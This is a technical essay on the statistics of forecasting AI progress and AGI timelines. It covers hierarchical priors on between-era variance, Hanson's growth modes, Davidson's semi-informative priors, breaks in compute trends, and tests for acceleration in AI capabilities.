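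A half-normal density with scale A falls as exp(−τ²/(2A²)), which outweighs the growth in exp(τ²/2) only if A is below 1. When the forecaster also has to estimate μ, A must be below about 0.82 with two eras and 0.87 with three. A τ of 1 means that a typical era differs from the average by a factor of about 2.7. That isn't an extreme assumption, since compute grew more than three times as fast after 2010 as before it.

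Near the limit, the expected rate depends almost entirely on the hyperprior. If the index rates are exactly 6 and 14, the expected rate is 13 points a year with a hyperprior scale of 0.5, 30 with a scale of 0.8, and infinite with a scale of 0.82. The median is 9.2 in all three cases, so a forecaster who works with logarithms should report the median and other percentiles instead of the mean.

*Coarsened data in small area estimation* (2026), a study that maps smoking behaviour, avoids infinite averages by replacing the half-normal with a thinner-tailed prior. The resulting average can still be implausibly large. With the smoking study's scale, the same prior would give the next AI era an expected rate above 10⁴⁵ points a year.

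### Chances of arrival

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't become infinite in this way, because a probability can't exceed one. If an era has a constant arrival rate h, the chance of AGI within T years is 1 − exp(−hT). If log h varies widely, AGI either almost never arrives or arrives almost at once in most possible eras, so its chance of arriving within T years is close to 0 or 1.

The forecaster's overall probability is an average over these possible eras, so it moves towards one half. The table shows this for a next era whose median arrival rate is 1% a year:

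| Standard deviation of log h | AGI within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rate known) | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3 | 11% | 29% | 57% |
| 10 | 34% | 43% | 52% |

In the bottom row, about three-quarters of possible eras have a ten-year chance below 1% or above 99%. The forecast for the first year has risen from 1% to 34%, even though the median rate is the same. If the forecaster knows the rates of two past eras exactly, a standard deviation of 10 corresponds to τ ≈ 8. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 1 gives 8% probability to values of τ above 8. The 34% comes from not knowing how much eras vary, but a forecaster could easily mistake it for evidence that AGI is close.

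### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson made a forecast of this kind for the whole economy in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He treats two million years of world output as a series of growth modes, each with its own doubling time. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and will double every 6.3 years once industry fully takes over. He places the growth of animal brains, which doubled in maximum size every 34 million years, before hunting.

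Hanson then asked how fast a further mode might be. He assumed that past and future jumps in the growth rate come from the same distribution, much as a hierarchical model assumes for rates. Because the assumption applies to jumps, each mode can be faster than the one before. He measured jumps in doublings, so a jump of 7.9 makes growth about 240 times as fast.

To handle the spread, he used each past jump as one possible value for the next. In his preferred model the jumps were 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2, which give the next mode a doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. He called this "remarkably precise". But even if his assumption is right, three past jumps leave a 50% chance that the next one falls outside their range. The last column of the table applies the t formula to his jumps:

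| Model | Past jumps, in doublings | Hanson's values for the next doubling time | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 3.5 days to 7 weeks |
| Preferred model, without brain growth | 7.9, 7.2 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 1.4 hours to 7 years |
| Sum of four exponentials | 7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 | 0.05 to 4 years | 3 hours to 480 years |

The precision depends on counting brain growth as a mode, although Hanson acknowledges that it isn't directly comparable with economic output. Without it there are only two jumps, and the interval runs from hours to years. The precision also depends on the choice of model. The sum of four exponentials fits the historical data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but it splits the move to industry into two smaller jumps. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) had given a range of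 one month to four years. In one abstract of the growth-modes paper, Hanson is more guarded, writing that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

His dates for the next transition vary even more. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did, the preferred model puts its end in 1976 or 1996. Using brain growth gives 2072. Hanson also refitted both models to data that stopped in 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while the preferred model predicted 22-fold. He concluded that growth rates are easier to predict than dates. But industrial growth had already begun by 1900, so this tests how well the models extend a known mode, which is easier than predicting a new one. The 6.3-year doubling time is itself a forecast; world output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which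 doubles it in roughly 23 years.

Critics have mostly questioned whether the modes exist. *Does economic history point toward a singularity* is an online debate about a review by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. In it, David Roodman objects that Hanson never specifies how the errors in his data behave, so nobody can rigorously test whether his model beats another. Roodman's own model uses a single, continuously accelerating curve. Paul Christiano adds that a model with three exponentials has more parameters, so any particular version of it starts out less probable. Garfinkel is more sympathetic to separate modes, because foraging, farming and industry seem to have grown for different reasons. But he considers the data very poor and thinks growth within the early modes may have been too messy to fit a clean exponential. Different causes would also weaken the forecast, because they give little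 reason to expect the next jump to resemble the earlier ones.

To critics who call his forecast too fantastic, Hanson replies that accurate forecasts made before farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic. He also allows that the economy may be near its limits, in which case no faster mode will come. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* accepts that there is no strong reason to expect a regular pattern in the modes, but still considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if a pattern exists. Roodman points out that Hanson could have extrapolated further, to a mode after next that might arrive within days and double output in seconds. He takes this as evidence that dividing growth into separate modes doesn't rule out runaway growth.

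A weaker conclusion requires much less evidence. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that explosive growth deserves some probability because growth has sped up greatly over history for reasons we don't fully understand. Christiano similarly thinks the record supports only "maybe, maybe not", but he considers even that an important correction for anyone who assumes the future will resemble the recent past. Two or three jumps can support this weaker conclusion, because it requires only that large changes in growth have happened before. Predicting a doubling time of two weeks also requires assuming that the next jump will be about as large as the earlier ones.

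## When no era has produced AGI

Forecasters can't measure the arrival rate of AGI in past eras as they can measure growth in compute, benchmark scores or economic output. The arrival rate is the chance per year that AGI is developed, given that it hasn't been developed yet. Every era of AI research has had zero successes so far, and because AGI can arrive only once, there will never be enough successes to compare eras.

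### What zero successes rule out

If an era has a constant arrival rate λ, the chance of getting through T years without AGI is exp(−λT). For two eras with rates λ₁ and λ₂ and lengths T₁ and T₂, the likelihood is therefore

L(λ₁, λ₂) = exp(−λ₁T₁ − λ₂T₂)

If the break is at 2012, the older era began in 1956 and lasted 56 years, and the current era has lasted 14. Neither has produced AGI, so high annual rates of arrival fit this record badly. At a constant 5.3% a year, the older era would have had only a one-in-twenty chance of ending without AGI. For the current era, a rate of 21% a year gives the same chance of no AGI so far. That rate is higher only because the era is shorter.

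The likelihood can't show that deep learning raised the arrival rate. It is 0.82 if the rate rose from 0.1% to 1% a year in 2012 and 0.93 if the rate stayed at 0.1%, so the record slightly favours no change. The same holds for any proposed rise, because lowering the current era's rate to match the older one always fits the absence of AGI better. The likelihood is highest when the rate is zero in both eras.

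The record is also little evidence that the rate stayed the same. A factor of 0.93/0.82, or about 1.1, would barely change the view of anyone who had a reason to expect a rise.

### A likelihood that barely depends on τ

Plausible arrival rates range over several orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to model their logarithms:

log λ_e ~ N(μ, τ²)

Here τ is the between-era standard deviation of the log rate. Suppose for now that the forecaster fixes the median rate at 1/300 a year, so that μ = log(1/300). The second column below gives the likelihood, averaged over the possible rates in each era. The third gives the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026, given the 14 years without it since 2012.

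| τ | Likelihood of no AGI in either era | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 6.5% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 5.5% |
| No limit | 0.25 | 0% |

The likelihood never falls below a quarter. At very large τ, each era is equally likely to produce AGI almost at once or almost never, so the probability that two eras both pass without it is ½ × ½, or a quarter. The likelihood at τ = 0 is therefore at most 3.2 times the likelihood at any other value.

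This makes the problem worse than it was for measured rates, where the likelihood falls toward zero at large τ. With arrival rates, the likelihood levels off at a positive value however many eras there are, so a flat prior on τ never gives a proper posterior. A half-Cauchy prior gives a proper one, but the posterior mean of τ is infinite for any number of eras.

The posterior for τ stays close to the hyperprior, as expected for a weakly identified parameter. Under a half-normal hyperprior with a scale of 1, the record lowers the median from 0.67 to just over 0.6. Under a half-Cauchy with the same scale, it lowers the median from 1 to about 0.76.

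This small shift toward similar eras depends on fixing the median rate, so it is not really evidence about how much eras differ. With the median fixed, raising τ also raises the average rate, to 2.5% a year at τ = 2, and seventy years without AGI are less likely when rates are high. If the forecaster instead fixes the average rate at 1/300, the likelihoods for τ = 0, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 0.81 and 0.87, which slightly favour eras that differ more.

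### Why the average rate also needs an informative prior

The running example could use a flat prior on μ because two measured rates provide a good deal of information about their average. Zero successes are evidence only that the average isn't high. As μ falls, the likelihood rises toward one and stays there, so a flat prior on μ gives an improper posterior. That posterior puts infinite weight on rates close to zero, and the forecaster would have to conclude that AGI will never arrive.

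If the prior is instead flat on the arrival rate λ itself, and both eras share one rate, the posterior is proportional to exp(−70λ), with a mean of 1/70 a year. This implies a 12.5% chance of AGI within ten years, compared with zero under the other prior, although both priors look neutral.

The second forecast is close to what Laplace's rule of succession gives. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is how often it has risen before. He assumed a fixed but unknown daily chance and put a flat prior on it. If we treat each year as a trial, then after N years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/(N + 2) chance that it arrives in the next year.

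In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson objects that the rule would have implied a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. The rule doesn't account for how rarely very ambitious research projects succeed so quickly. Because it starts out too optimistic, it is still too optimistic after decades of failure. Davidson compares using the rule to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about one more month.

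### Davidson's rule

Davidson replaces the 2 in Laplace's rule with a number m that the forecaster chooses:

chance of AGI next year = 1/(N + m)

At the start, when N is zero, the chance is 1/m. The forecaster reasons as if m trials had already taken place and one of them had succeeded, and then adds N real failures. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure over the next k years, almost everything cancels, which leaves

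chance of AGI within k years = k/(N + m + k − 1)

To choose m, Davidson compares AGI with four reference classes, or groups of similar cases:

| Reference class | Suggested chance in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic reading |
| Other transformative technologies that researchers are now pursuing | Below 1/100 |
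| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Davidson gives the most weight to the first class. He lists 11 examples of it, with a median completion time of 75 years, but acknowledges that lists of successes are biased. The third class has only two clear members, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI least. He settles on a central value of 1/300 and a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100. He calls all of the arguments fairly weak and thinks someone could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

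When each year counts as one trial, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a visual guide to the framework, mistakenly gives this as his first-year chance, which would make m equal to 25 instead of 300.

### Pooling by choice of start date

The rule has no between-era variance. Instead, the forecaster chooses when to start counting failures. Davidson calls this date the regime start-time and defines it as one before which failure is very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. Counting from 1956 pools the two eras completely, because a failure in 1960 then matters as much as one in 2020. Counting from 2012 with the same m corresponds to no pooling. The table applies the ten-year formula from the end of 2026, with N equal to 70 or 14. The last column shows the chance, as of 1956, of seventy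 years without AGI under each value of m.

| First-year chance | AGI within ten years, counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 | Seventy years without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% | 1.4% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 14% | 41% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% | 59% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 81% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.93% | 0.98% | 93% |

Dropping the older era more than triples the forecast under Laplace's rule, but adds half a percentage point with m = 300. A forecaster who expected AGI to take centuries isn't surprised by seventy years of failure, so excluding 56 of those years hardly changes the forecast. Within Davidson's preferred range, m matters much more than the start date. Going from 1/1,000 to 1/100 multiplies the pooled forecast by six, while dropping the older era raises it by at most 45%.

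The hyperprior has a more limited effect on an arrival forecast than it had on a measured break, because a strong prior on the average rate leaves the older era with little to add. The uncertainty now comes from m instead of τ, and it is larger.

A late start implies that τ is roughly 1.3. When m is large, the prior on the annual chance is close to an exponential distribution, and the logarithm of an exponential variable has a standard deviation of about 1.3. In the hierarchical model, this spread combines uncertainty about the average that the eras share with variation between eras. Counting from 1956 assigns all of the spread to the shared average, so τ is zero, while counting from 2012 assigns all of it to differences between eras, so τ is about 1.3. Partial pooling would split the spread between the two, which a forecaster can't do by choosing a single start date.

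The spread of 1.3 is itself a choice. Davidson controls it through the number of virtual successes, v, in a more general form of the rule:

chance of AGI next year = 1/(m + N/v)

With m = 100, a hundred years of failure lowers the annual chance to 1/1,100 if v is 0.1, to 1/200 if v is 1, and to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson finds the first update far too large and the last too small, so he prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. This is a sensible way to choose a prior when the data can't determine one, but it relies on his judgment of what update is reasonable.

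### Davidson's own start dates

Davidson tested several start dates, none of them 2012. The latest calendar date is 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the human brain first became affordable. These are his chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020:

| First-year chance | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
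| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 therefore raises the forecast from about 9% to 12% with m = 100, and by less with a larger m. The last column is based on the idea that people have been trying to automate their work for as long as societies have existed. Davidson rejects those numbers because they give a year in antiquity the same weight as a year of modern research.

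His correction is the closest the framework comes to partial pooling. He weights each earlier year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, the last measured by the growth of French GDP per person. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as 168, 220 or 139 trials. With m = 100, the chance of AGI by 2036 comes to between 4% and 5%. Including the earlier years still lowers the forecast from 8.9%, but by much less than if each counted as a full trial.

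A forecaster could use the same method to discount the years from 1956 to 2012. If each of those years counted as half a trial, the ten-year chance from 2026 with m = 100 would be 6.6%, between the 5.6% from pooling the eras and the 8.1% from splitting them. The forecaster would have to justify the one-half, much as a hierarchical modeller has to justify a scale for τ.

### Counting researchers or compute instead of years

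Davidson also lets the number of trials depend on the resources going into AI research. In one version, a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, which is typical of a research field, there is one trial a year. His preferred estimate of the growth rate for AI was 11%, which gives nearly three trials a year and raised his central forecast for 2036 from 4% to 8%. A similar version based on the computation used to train the largest systems gave a forecast of 15%.

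With more trials in the record, the absence of AGI is more surprising and the start date matters more. Under his high-end assumptions, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises the researcher-based forecast from 15% to 25%, but the calendar-year forecast only from 9% to 12%.

Measuring the record in doublings of compute instead of years also changes how much of it belongs to each era. At the growth rates that Sevilla and colleagues measured, training compute doubled about 32 times between 1956 and 2010. If the later pace of 2.0 doublings a year has continued, it has doubled about 32 more times since. Each era then makes up about half the record of failure, although the first lasted more than three times as long. If each doubling has the same chance of producing AGI, the annual arrival rate more than tripled at the deep-learning break. That increase comes entirely from the growth of compute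 and the assumption about doublings, because there are no arrivals from which to estimate it.

Davidson accepts that a fixed chance per trial is unrealistic, because AGI probably requires many steps and could hardly have arrived in 1957. He tested models in which several tasks must all succeed, some of them in sequence. The annual chance of AGI in these models starts near zero, climbs for decades and then slowly declines. When he set the models to give the same chance of success in the first hundred years as the simple rule, their annual chances were within a factor of two of the rule's after about fifty years. This agreement depends on not knowing how many steps remain. A forecaster who knew that several independent steps were unsolved would get a much lower chance.

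### Weights on early and late starts

Davidson chose by intuition how much weight to give different start dates. His low-end estimate uses only 1956. His central estimate puts 85% of the weight on rules that start in 1956 and 15% on a late-starting rule based on compute. That rule starts counting when developers first train a system with about as much computation as it would take to run a human brain for a couple of weeks. His high-end estimate puts 20% on early starts and 80% on late ones.

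Davidson then updates the weights according to the probability each rule assigned to AGI by 2020. This update is needed for consistency, which he illustrates with a button that has a 50% chance of never making a sound and a 50% chance of making one on half of all presses. Someone who keeps those odds fixed after each silent press will calculate a 58% chance of a sound in the first three presses, even though they also believe there is a 50% chance the button never makes one.

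The update barely changes the weights on start dates. With m = 100, a rule that starts in 1956 gave a 59% chance of no AGI in the 70 years to the end of 2026, and a rule that starts in 2012 gave an 88% chance of none in the 14 years it counts. The ratio is 1.5, so a 15% weight on the late start rises to 21%. With m = 300, it rises only to 17%. Davidson found a similarly small change when he gave equal weight to the very late compute rule and to a calendar-year rule starting in 1956 with m = 300. The compute rule's weight rose from 50% to 55% by 2020.

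A late start gains weight because it yields fewer predictions that could fail, so the direction of the update is not evidence for a break either. A rule that started counting today would gain the most, but by a factor of at most 1.7 with m = 100 and 1.2 with m = 300. A forecaster's final weights therefore stay close to the ones chosen at the start.

Davidson also gives some initial weight to AGI being impossible, 10% in his central estimate. Unlike the weights on the start dates, this weight can rise a lot as attempts to build AGI fail, if m is small. An initial weight of 20% grows to 23% by 2020 with m = 300, to 29% with m = 100 and to 67% with m = 10. He takes the last result as a strong reason to avoid starting points as optimistic as m = 10.

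### The forecasts of 2021 and the view from 2026

Davidson published the framework in 2021. Combining all of his rules, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%, and the chance by 2100 at 20%. These estimates use only the history of research inputs, the reference classes and the fact that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. He did not mean them as complete forecasts, because by design they leave out how capable AI systems are and how fast those systems are improving.

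At the time, Davidson thought this omission made his near-term chances too high, because the best systems were clearly far from AGI. Also assuming no AGI by the end of 2025 lowered his central estimate for 2036 to 4.6%.

Current systems push most forecasts in the opposite direction. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the site's definition of AGI is less demanding than many. Compute-based models also give central estimates in the 2030s. Under the calendar-year rule with m = 300, the annual chance falls from 1/364 to 1/370 over the six years to the end of 2026, just as it would have if AI had made no progress.

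Models of this kind are no longer prominent. Sarma and colleagues don't include them among their four main forecasting methods, though under compute-based models they do discuss Davidson's later model of how quickly AI could speed up its own development. This omission is indirect evidence of how forecasters regard the older approach, but it fits Davidson's advice to rely on the framework less as direct evidence becomes more informative.

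The framework still helps answer the argument that AGI must be far away because seventy years of work have failed to produce it. Epoch AI also concluded in 2022 that this failure is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. With m = 100, seventy failures reduce the annual chance from 1% to 0.6%. With m = 300, they reduce it from 0.33% to 0.27%, so anyone who thinks the chance is far lower must have a reason other than the past failures.

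## Choosing the eras changes the answer

Davidson had to pick one date from which to count failures, while a forecaster who uses a hierarchical model has to list all the eras. The choice of eras affects the result even when nobody disputes the data. If the compute record is divided into two eras, with 0.6 and 2.0 doublings a year, the 95% interval for τ runs from 0.44 to 32 doublings a year. Counting the large-scale models as a third era lowers the upper limit to 4.4.

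### How analysts divided the compute record

The first analyses used two eras. Sevilla and colleagues recount that in 2018, Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI fitted a trend to 15 systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. A year later, Sastry and others added ten papers from before 2012 and found a doubling time of about two years for the earlier period. The 2018 study had started with AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and that starting point became the boundary between the eras.

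Sevilla and colleagues moved the boundary to 2010 because by then researchers commonly trained large models on graphics chips, a few deep networks were already highly competitive, and speech recognition was turning to deep learning. The compute data show no visible jump in either 2010 or 2012, and the choice between them changes the doubling times only slightly. Starting the later era in 2010 or 2012 gives it a doubling time of 5.6 or 5.7 months, respectively, and gives the earlier era one of 21.3 or 19.6 months.

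Where an era ends can matter more than where it starts. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted one trend to the systems in their own dataset from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a game-playing program released about five years later, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the 2018 result. Extending the same fit to early 2022 raised the doubling time to 5.7 months.

They drew the boundary of the large-scale era differently, first picking out by eye the systems that used unusually large amounts of compute, then setting a numerical threshold that reproduced their selection. It is unclear whether compute grew at a distinct rate among these systems. Among models that set a compute record, the doubling time after 2015 is about a year if the fit includes two versions of the Go program AlphaGo. Without them, the pace is similar to that of 2010–2015. The clearest change in 2015 was a jump of two to three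 orders of magnitude in the level of compute, which a hierarchical model of growth rates leaves out.

With three times as much data, running to May 2024, Epoch AI found another boundary around 2018, when growth in the training compute of frontier models slowed. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For each type of curve, Epoch chose the break date with the best score on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and required at least ten models on each side of the break. The table shows how the result changes with the choice of models and curve. The ranges come from refitting the curves to resampled data.

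| Models | Jump in level allowed? | Best break date (range) | Growth per year after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, without the two AlphaGo systems | No | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) | 4.2 times |
| Frontier, without the two AlphaGo systems | Yes | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) | 4.8 times |
| Frontier, all systems | No | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) | 3.3 times |
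| Frontier, all systems | Yes | June 2018 (December 2016 to April 2019) | 4.4 times |
| Ten largest language models | No | June 2020 (April 2019 to December 2021) | 5.0 times |
| All notable models | No | December 2018 (November 2013 to October 2023) | 5.6 times |

Across the four frontier fits, the newest era's rate ranges from 1.7 to 2.3 doublings a year. Among all notable models, the best-fitting break also falls in 2018, but growth speeds up after it instead of slowing down. That break doesn't reliably improve on a single exponential, so Epoch AI doesn't count it. A forecaster who starts from the same database could therefore list either a slowdown in 2018 or no break after 2010.

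Epoch AI suggests a possible cause for the frontier slowdown, though it isn't confident in it. Before 2018, experiments were small relative to the available hardware, so developers could scale them up quickly, whereas later growth required large dedicated clusters. If this is right, the fast growth before 2018 was a one-off catch-up, and a forecaster would have reason to doubt that a similar era could come again.

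### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration in capability

Epoch AI's April 2026 study, the most thorough attempt to find a boundary in the capability record, compared eight curves on four measures. Two of the measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Epoch AI built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

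| Curve | What it assumes about the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Single line | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One constant rate for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | Constant, or with one break if that scores better |
| Log-augmented line | Rises with the logarithm of time |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
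| Hyperbolic | Rises without limit as a particular date approaches |

Only the reasoning split and the piecewise line can divide the record into eras. The last five curves let progress speed up smoothly.

Epoch AI scored the curves by expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates forecasting. For the index, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict later ones. It then added one observation at a time, refitting and predicting again after each, until the record ended. The main score was the typical error on models released within six months of each cutoff, a horizon it chose in advance. Epoch AI repeated the tests with four ways of preparing the data, such as keeping only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from three large developers. It also dropped observations to see whether the curves' ranking changed.

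The reasoning split did best on the index, the time horizon and the mathematics measure. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single line did best and Epoch AI found no acceleration. This may be because developers did not train their models for such a restricted setting. But WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

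The reasoning split amounts to no pooling, or an infinite τ, because Epoch AI fits each line only to its own group of models. Late in the record, partial pooling would have given nearly the same slopes, since with standard errors of 1.2 and 0.6 on the index slopes, a τ of 3 points a year would keep 91% of the measured difference. Partial pooling would have mattered most soon after September 2024, when the first reasoning models had appeared and their slope was estimated from only a few scores.

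Cross-validation also can't correct for hindsight in the choice of boundary. Epoch AI estimated the slopes from earlier data only, but it added the reasoning split to the list of candidates in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had done well. A forecaster in mid-2024 would not have known to include it. Epoch AI acknowledges that the split isn't clean, because within the same few months developers also began using more computing power to run models and more reinforcement learning to train them.

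### Break dates chosen after seeing the data

Letting an algorithm find the break removes one kind of hindsight but introduces false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and fitted a line with a single break to the frontier models. It counted an acceleration as detected if the slope at least doubled. The best-fitting break was in April 2024, about five months before the first reasoning model, and the slope rose by a factor of 1.95, just short of the threshold.

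Ho and colleagues then ran the procedure on simulated histories with no acceleration. It still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. They therefore recommend using the procedure to prompt further investigation, not to prove acceleration.

False alarms are common partly because the procedure searches for the date. A test at two standard errors gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when applied to one date fixed in advance, but gives at least one false alarm 37% of the time when applied to ten unrelated dates. The increase would be smaller in a real record, where neighbouring dates share most of their data, but an analyst who reports only the date with the strongest result will still overstate the evidence for a break.

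Analysts have continued to propose new boundaries. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its main finding is that the pace doubled after October 2025. METR notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

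Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research and development, although AI has automated some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

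| Analysis | Measure | Break | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | April 2024 | 1.95 times |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| Epoch AI | METR time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Three of four measures | Arrival of reasoning models | 2 to 3 times |
| METR | Anthropic's models | October 2025 | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
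| TasteVal | Efficiency in choosing experiments | December 2025 | 4.7 times |
| Google | Internal index | None | None |

The first two rows use nearly the same method, so they don't confirm each other independently. The others differ in what they measure and whose models they include, and some of the disagreement may be real. If Anthropic sped up in late 2025 and Google didn't, a boundary in 2025 would fit Anthropic's history but not the whole field's.

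The same graph can be divided into eras in several ways. In a LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models with other trend lines. When the trend could both jump and change slope at the appearance of Anthropic's larger Mythos models, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Moving the break ten weeks later raised the ratio to 1.69. Leaving out the Mythos models gave a recent slope of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models alone. Both ratios fall within METR's interval, so dprkay's versions don't refute the acceleration, but they give different rates for the newest era. dprkay also says the pattern could be noise.

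### Splitting one era into two

Suppose the forecaster in the running example cuts the later era in half and finds that both halves ran at exactly 14 points a year. The list of rates changes from 6 and 14 to 6, 14 and 14. The chi-square interval for τ changes a lot, even though nothing new has happened in AI. The table extends the example to more cuts and treats the measured rates as exact.

| Rates on the list | 95% interval for τ | 95% prediction interval for the next era |
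|---|---|---|
| 6, 14 | 2.5 to 181 | −78 to 98 |
| 6, 14, 14 | 2.4 to 29 | −12 to 34 |
| 6 and three 14s | 2.3 to 15 | −2 to 26 |
| 6 and nine 14s | 1.7 to 4.6 | 7 to 19 |

A single cut lowers the upper limit on τ from 181 to 29 points a year. If τ were 181, two independent eras would almost never have the same rate, so the match between the halves counts in the formula as strong evidence against a large τ. But the halves match because they belong to the same regime. With nine pieces, the forecaster appears to know the next era's rate to within 6 points a year, despite having observed only one change of regime.

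Measurement error also distorts the estimate of the current rate. The standard error of a slope grows as the period shrinks, so an era half as long has a standard error 2.8 times as large, or 8.5 points a year instead of 3. With τ fixed at 3, the estimate for the current era then falls from 12.0 to 9.1 points a year, because each half is so noisy that the model pulls it most of the way toward an average dominated by the old era. Fitting the halves separately also ignores the progress from one half to the other, which is much of the evidence about the slope.

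A forecaster who has reason to study shorter periods can add a level to the model, so that periods vary around their regime's rate with one spread and regimes vary around the overall average with another, τ. If two halves of one regime have similar rates, the estimated spread within regimes falls, but τ remains almost as uncertain as before. The forecaster still has to decide which periods belong to the same regime.

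### More benchmarks and models do not add eras

The number of benchmarks and AI models grows every month, which makes it tempting to treat them as extra information about τ. To see why they aren't, write the rate of progress on benchmark b during era e as

r_eb = θ_e + g_b + w_eb

where θ_e is the era's general rate, g_b is how much faster or slower progress on that benchmark tends to be, and w_eb is a departure specific to that benchmark in that era, with a standard deviation of ω. Subtracting the older era's rate from the newer one's removes g_b:

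break on benchmark b = (θ₂ − θ₁) + (w₂b − w₁b)

Averaging over n benchmarks shrinks the variance of the second bracket to 2ω²/n, so with enough benchmarks the forecaster would know θ₂ − θ₁ almost exactly. But that difference is the same on every benchmark, so it is still a single draw from the distribution that τ describes. A thousand benchmarks would leave the interval for τ at 2.5 to 181 points a year, and so would extra AI models.

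Many benchmarks do help to estimate ω, which measures how much the break varies from task to task. Epoch AI's four measures suggest that ω is substantial, since progress sped up on three of them but not on WeirdML. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can use those checks in training. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have accelerated as much. In forecasting how soon AI will master a particular kind of work, ω may matter as much as τ. New benchmarks outside programming and mathematics would help to estimate ω more precisely.

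Training compute also grew at different rates in different fields. Between 2009 and 2022, it doubled about 2.0 times a year in computer vision, 2.5 in language and 1.8 in a mixed group of smaller fields, according to Sevilla and colleagues. These rates all come from roughly one era, so a forecaster who entered them as three eras would confuse differences between fields with differences between periods.

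Benchmarks can also be double-counted. Ho and colleagues note that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would double its weight in their scale. The mathematics measure in the April 2026 study shares benchmarks with the main index, so the study's four measures are fewer than four independent pieces of evidence.

### Are eras exchangeable?

The hierarchical model assumes that the order of the eras doesn't matter, which is called exchangeability. The eras can differ, but the forecaster must have no reason, before seeing the data, to expect a particular one to be faster.

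Eras of AI fit this assumption poorly. Growing investment is one reason to expect later eras to be faster. Analysts also put boundaries where the rate changed, so neighbouring eras differ more than periods chosen without looking at the data would. The eras' labels often describe the result as well. For example, a period that begins with a "slowdown" is slow by definition, and Sevilla and colleagues selected the large-scale systems for their high compute.

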